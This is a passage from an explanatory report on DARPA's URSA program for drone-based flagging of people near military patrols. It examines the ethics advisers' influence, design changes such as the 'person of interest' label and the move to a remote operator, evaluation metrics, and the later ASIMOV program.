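Besides analyzing video, Kitware was to help examine the legal, moral and ethical questions and study how software can explain its results. Kitware wrote that when software infers something from poor data, it should be able to show what other conditions would fit the same observations. For URSA, that could mean telling a supervisor that a man who ignored a loudspeaker might be deaf. Kitware also warned that image-recognition systems can fail because of biased training data or deliberate manipulation. For example, an enemy might wear a printed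 pattern that stops a detector from recognizing him as a person.

Phase 2 was to involve much more field testing, from 2020 through the spring of 2022. The contract number that Kitware cites contains the code for fiscal 2020, which suggests DARPA had signed the contract by the end of September 2020. An article from the trade publisher Halldale reports that DARPA later honored Nick Paul, an AI engineer at SoarTech, for his URSA work under a scheme for promising early-career researchers. In the same article, SoarTech's chief financial officer says the company is the prime contractor on both URSA and In the Moment, a later DARPA program on trusting algorithms with difficult decisions. The article gives no field results, and Kitware's account of Phase 2 covers only the team's plans.

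### The testbed and the unaided observer

DARPA opened URSA's testbed to other researchers through the NEED call in October 2020. Intelligence Community News describes the testbed as an environment for developing systems that help human decision-makers, using autonomous machines that can perceive and move around their surroundings. Each NEED project could receive up to $1 million over two phases. The call came from DARPA's Defense Sciences Office, whereas URSA had begun in the Tactical Technology Office, so at least some of the behavioral research had moved to another part of the agency. DARPA's summary of URSA doesn't name the manager who succeeded Root.

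DARPA's measure for the whole system is the change in sensitivity and specificity compared with an unaided observer. This has an advantage over the share of alerts that are correct, which depends heavily on how common hostile people are. Sensitivity and specificity can in principle stay the same from one place to another if people behave the same way in both.

Sensitivity and specificity can move in opposite directions. Suppose a soldier watching alone flags 40 percent of hostile people and 5 percent of harmless ones, and with URSA he flags 70 percent and 10 percent. His sensitivity has risen by 30 points and his specificity has fallen by only five, but on a street with one hostile person among 1,000, he now flags about 100 harmless people instead of 50, and each person he flags is slightly less likely to be hostile.

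The comparison also changes two things at once, because the unaided person has neither machine perception nor any way to engage people. If the full system does better, the improvement might come entirely from the cameras and tracking software, with the staged interactions adding nothing. To find out, DARPA would also have to test one person with only the machine perception and another with only the ability to engage people.

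Someone who can only watch is also a poor substitute for the foot patrol that URSA was supposed to improve on. A soldier on patrol can greet a man in a doorway, ask what he is doing there and check his answer with the shopkeeper next door.

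## How the finished system differed from the announced one

The finished URSA system was more limited than the one DARPA had set out to build. Its software could label someone a "person of interest" but never a threat, and it did not assess anyone's intent. DARPA had also imagined a device that soldiers would wear on the wrist, but an operator far behind the fighting ran the system instead.

Arthur Holland Michel reported these changes in *Inside the messy ethics of making war with machines* (2023), an MIT Technology Review article reposted by UNDEF, Argentina's defense university. His source was Brian Williams (not the Williams who interviewed Root for FCW) of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the Defense Department. Williams led the advisers who urged the changes, so he knew the reasons firsthand, but he may have remembered the advice DARPA took better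 than the advice it rejected.

### Advice before contracts

Root told Defense One that the advisers met before any company was under contract. He said that in earlier programs, DARPA might have considered ethics only at the end. He described to FCW a panel of lawyers, ethicists, philosophers and academics who met every quarter and gave written technical guidance.

Owen Daniels and his colleague Brian Williams explain how such guidance turns legal duties into design requirements in *Day Zero Ethics for Military AI* (2020), a DARPA-funded article for War on the Rocks. They start from the rule that soldiers must treat a person of unknown status as a civilian. If the software's classification of someone is uncertain, it must therefore check with a human operator before doing anything that might cause that person disproportionate harm. The check takes time, so the designers have to work out how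 quickly the system moves from a decision to an action and leave the operator long enough to review the case.

The legal rule about doubt affects how far ahead of a patrol the drones must search, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a patrol and a pedestrian are walking toward each other, each at 1.4 meters per second. If a drone flags the pedestrian when he is 200 meters from the patrol, they will meet in 71 seconds. An operator who needs a minute to review the case and 20 seconds to radio the squad leader will be too late. If the drone flags him at 400 meters, the squad leader will have about a minute to act.

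The Defense Department did not accept that rule until 2023, so the advisers designed for a stricter reading of the law than the soldiers who might use the system had to follow.

Daniels and Williams also wanted developers to keep a plain-language record of what their system depended on and where it could fail. Developers would prepare it by walking through a mission step by step and marking each point where control passed between machine and person. A walkthrough of DARPA's 2018 example would have shown that the flash-bang comes before the supervisor's alert.

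The advisers had asked for a system that was easier to explain, with a more intuitive interface that was less likely to bias its user. Crootof wrote in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* that URSA's developers welcomed many of the recommendations as simply good engineering. The companies changed their designs accordingly, which gave the operator more information and options.

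In a podcast, Frazier, Crootof and Patja's *Rebecca Crootof on AI, DARPA, and the ELSI Framework* (2024), law professor Rebecca Crootof described advising a DARPA program that planned to test whether ethical advice was useful by applying it in one track of the work and not in another. The advisers didn't know about this plan. The companies kept wanting to adopt the recommendations, so DARPA dropped the comparison. She said the team that adopted the most advice was the only one to meet all the technical goals and reach the next phase, and the program stayed on schedule.

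She didn't name the program, but it was almost certainly URSA. Stanford Law School's 2020 biography of her says she consulted for the Institute for Defense Analyses, and Kitware reported that only SoarTech's team advanced to URSA's second phase. If the program was URSA, the other teams missed at least one goal, which would explain why DARPA kept only one team.

The story is weaker evidence that the advice improved the software, because a well-run team might both listen to advisers and write better code, and there were only three or four teams to compare. The track without advice could have helped settle this.

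### "Person of interest" instead of "threat"

DARPA originally wanted URSA to "detect hostile forces and establish positive identification" before troops met anyone. The system would have identified people as hostile. The finished software was still meant to help uncover ambushes, but it could only flag people for its operator's attention.

Holland Michel gives two reasons for the change. The advisers hoped a milder label would keep a soldier from jumping to the wrong conclusion. Brian Williams also pointed out that no court had affirmed that a machine could legally designate a person a threat. He conceded that no court had found it illegal either, and that some military operators might not share his group's cautious reading of the law.

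The legal reason is the weaker of the two. Courts seldom review a battlefield tool before anyone has used it, so the lack of a ruling proves little. A less cautious officer could argue that the software, like a scout who radios "threat on the roof," isn't making a legal designation, because the commander still decides whether to fire.

But people don't treat computers like scouts. Crootof said in the podcast that many studies had found that human supervisors tend to defer to a computer's decisions, and mentioned drivers who had followed their navigation systems into the ocean. Hostile people are also so rare on an ordinary street that nearly everyone the system labeled a "threat" would be harmless.

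The milder label, "person of interest," covers very different cases. It applies both to a man who ignored one loudspeaker warning and to a man whom a drone has filmed carrying a rifle into an empty house. A busy operator could give both the same attention. Holland Michel illustrates the danger with a soldier who doubts his computerized gunsight when it has correctly marked a sniper, and whose teammates suffer because he hesitates. URSA's operator would have to read the evidence behind each label to avoid a similar mistake.

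The display could also undo the effect of the change in wording. Crootof told Holland Michel that red dots on a screen would have a different subconscious effect from "little happy faces", even if both marked people of interest. Holland Michel noted that two companies' demonstration videos of computerized gunsights show targets in blood-red boxes.

### Facts, judgments and the choice of whom to flag

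According to Brian Williams, DARPA at first wanted URSA to discern a person's intent autonomously but dropped that goal at his group's urging. Root was still talking about learning people's intentions in the spring of 2019, so the goal outlasted the first meetings.

Holland Michel gives no separate reason for this change, but Daniels and Williams had described an obstacle. They wrote that researchers knew too little about how reliably image recognition worked for some kinds of human behavior. Data on particular combat environments mostly didn't exist, so developers often relied on soldiers' recollections. Software trained that way could easily learn the soldiers' assumptions about who looks dangerous.

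Paul Scharre, another of the program's advisers, prefers machines that present facts to machines that make judgments, which is one guide to what to automate. A system that reports that a man kept walking after the second warning is presenting a fact, at least if the tracking is right, but one that calls him hostile is making a judgment. Scharre told Defense One that machines weren't very good at answering whether someone is a combatant, and he and Root agreed that machines lack context.

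The distinction is hard to maintain once the software selects whom to flag. If 1,000 people walk down a street and the operator sees files on only 100, the software has already given those 100 priority over the rest. Even if each file contains only facts, the selection depends on which behaviors the developers considered suspicious and how much of them should trigger an alert. If they chose those behaviors because hostile people show them more often, the software is estimating hostility even if it never displays the estimate.

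The people the software doesn't flag may matter more than the people it does. An operator can look at a flagged man, decide that he is waiting for a bus and dismiss the alert. But nobody reviews a lookout whom the software missed, so no operator corrects the error.

A commander could leave much less judgment to the software by setting a rule that doesn't depend on intent, such as flagging everyone who comes within 100 meters of the patrol. A person would have chosen that rule, and anyone could understand it. But on a busy street it would flag nearly everybody, so it would be useless as a filter. Making the filter more useful requires building more judgment into the software.

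Dropping automated judgment of intent was still a real change. An operator can question a list of observations much more easily than the word "hostile", for example by noticing that a man who ignored three warnings is wearing headphones. But the operator must now do the reasoning about probability that the software was supposed to take over, and people who have just read about the ignored warnings are unlikely to guess that the man is probably harmless.

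DARPA has not updated its public description of URSA to match the finished system. In April 2026 its program page still gave URSA's purpose as "rapidly discriminating hostile intent and filtering out threats". DARPA used nearly the same words in *Integrating ELSI* (2024), a podcast episode that presents URSA as an example of taking ethical and legal advice. The wording may be left over from 2018. It could also describe the machines and their operator together, since the operator can still judge intent from the evidence the software supplies.

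### From the wrist to a dedicated operator

A wrist-worn device would have suited Root's original idea of a soldier who knows something about a stranger before the stranger comes into view. It would have sent the information directly to the soldier, with nobody in between to delay or distort it.

Brian Williams told Holland Michel that the advisers called the idea inadvisable "in the very first working group meeting". The advisers began meeting before DARPA awarded the contracts, so they probably objected before any company had started building. They objected because responsible use required the user to slow down, which people under fire can't do.

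Courtney Bowman of the software company Palantir calls such deliberate delays "engineered inefficiencies". One example is requiring a second source of intelligence before anyone acts on a computer's report of enemy movement. An operator at a desk can replay the video or send another drone, but a soldier behind a wall would probably glance at the display on his wrist and act on whatever it showed.

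The move gave the operator time but created a bottleneck. If software flags 100 people out of 1,000 and each review takes a minute, one operator needs an hour and 40 minutes to review them all. On a street where 1,000 people pass every hour, he falls behind. The military would then have to add operators, raise the threshold for an alert and miss more hostile people, or accept hurried reviews.

The remote operator also misses some of what a soldier on the scene can perceive. He can't hear the tone of a shout or notice that the shopkeepers have closed early unless the sensors pick it up. He needs a working radio link to the patrol, and his messages will be short. A nervous squad leader may hear "Person of interest, gray jacket, coming your way" as "threat", and so could miss the careful distinction on the operator's screen in the last few seconds.

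Other military projects were moving toward faster decisions. Holland Michel reports that the US Army said it had cut its targeting cycle from 20 minutes to 20 seconds in live tests.

### What became of URSA

URSA had ended by May 2024, when DARPA described it in the past tense in the podcast notes. DARPA's program page does not mention a transfer to the Army or Marine Corps. Holland Michel, who wrote that DARPA had built the system, did not report that any unit used it.

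The later program most like a successor to URSA is Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV). According to its public page, DARPA's *ASIMOV*, the program aims to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. In its 2024 call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program*, DARPA asked companies to simulate increasingly difficult scenarios and score how existing algorithms performed in them. By the end of the first of two one-year phases, a benchmark had to measure 80 percent of the scenarios correctly.

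ASIMOV concentrates on autonomous weapons, whereas Daniels and Williams insisted that URSA was not a weapons system. The New Republic reported that DARPA's 2024 budget request allotted ASIMOV $5 million, with $22 million to follow in 2025. The philosopher Peter Asaro told the magazine that ethics isn't quantitative and that people develop moral character partly by learning from their poor decisions.

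ASIMOV has a few things in common with URSA, but they don't show that it grew out of URSA. Both programs had ethical and legal advisers, and Kitware worked on both. In the call, DARPA also stated that "recent DARPA programs" had performed better when developers explicitly built military operational values into the technology. This resembles Crootof's account, but DARPA didn't name the programs. DARPA (2024) did not mention URSA when it announced ASIMOV's seven contractors that December. ASIMOV's manager joined the agency in August 2022, a few months after URSA's second phase was due to finish (DARPA, *Timothy Klausutis*).

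SoarTech similarly worked on both URSA and In the Moment, the program on trusting algorithms with difficult decisions. In the podcast, DARPA presented both as programs that took ethical advice, but did not say that one had led to the other.

The legacy of the advisory work is better documented. Crootof became DARPA's first visiting scholar on the ethical, legal and societal implications of research, and she told Frazier that her experience on the unnamed program had convinced her that such advice improves technology. She set up a process for the planners of each new program to discuss its possible consequences with an adviser. DARPA was already advertising for the next scholar in *Taking a deeper dive into ELSI implications of new technologies and capabilities* (2024). Crootof said she would consider the process a failure if staff held one conversation, filled in the worksheet and considered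 the matter closed.
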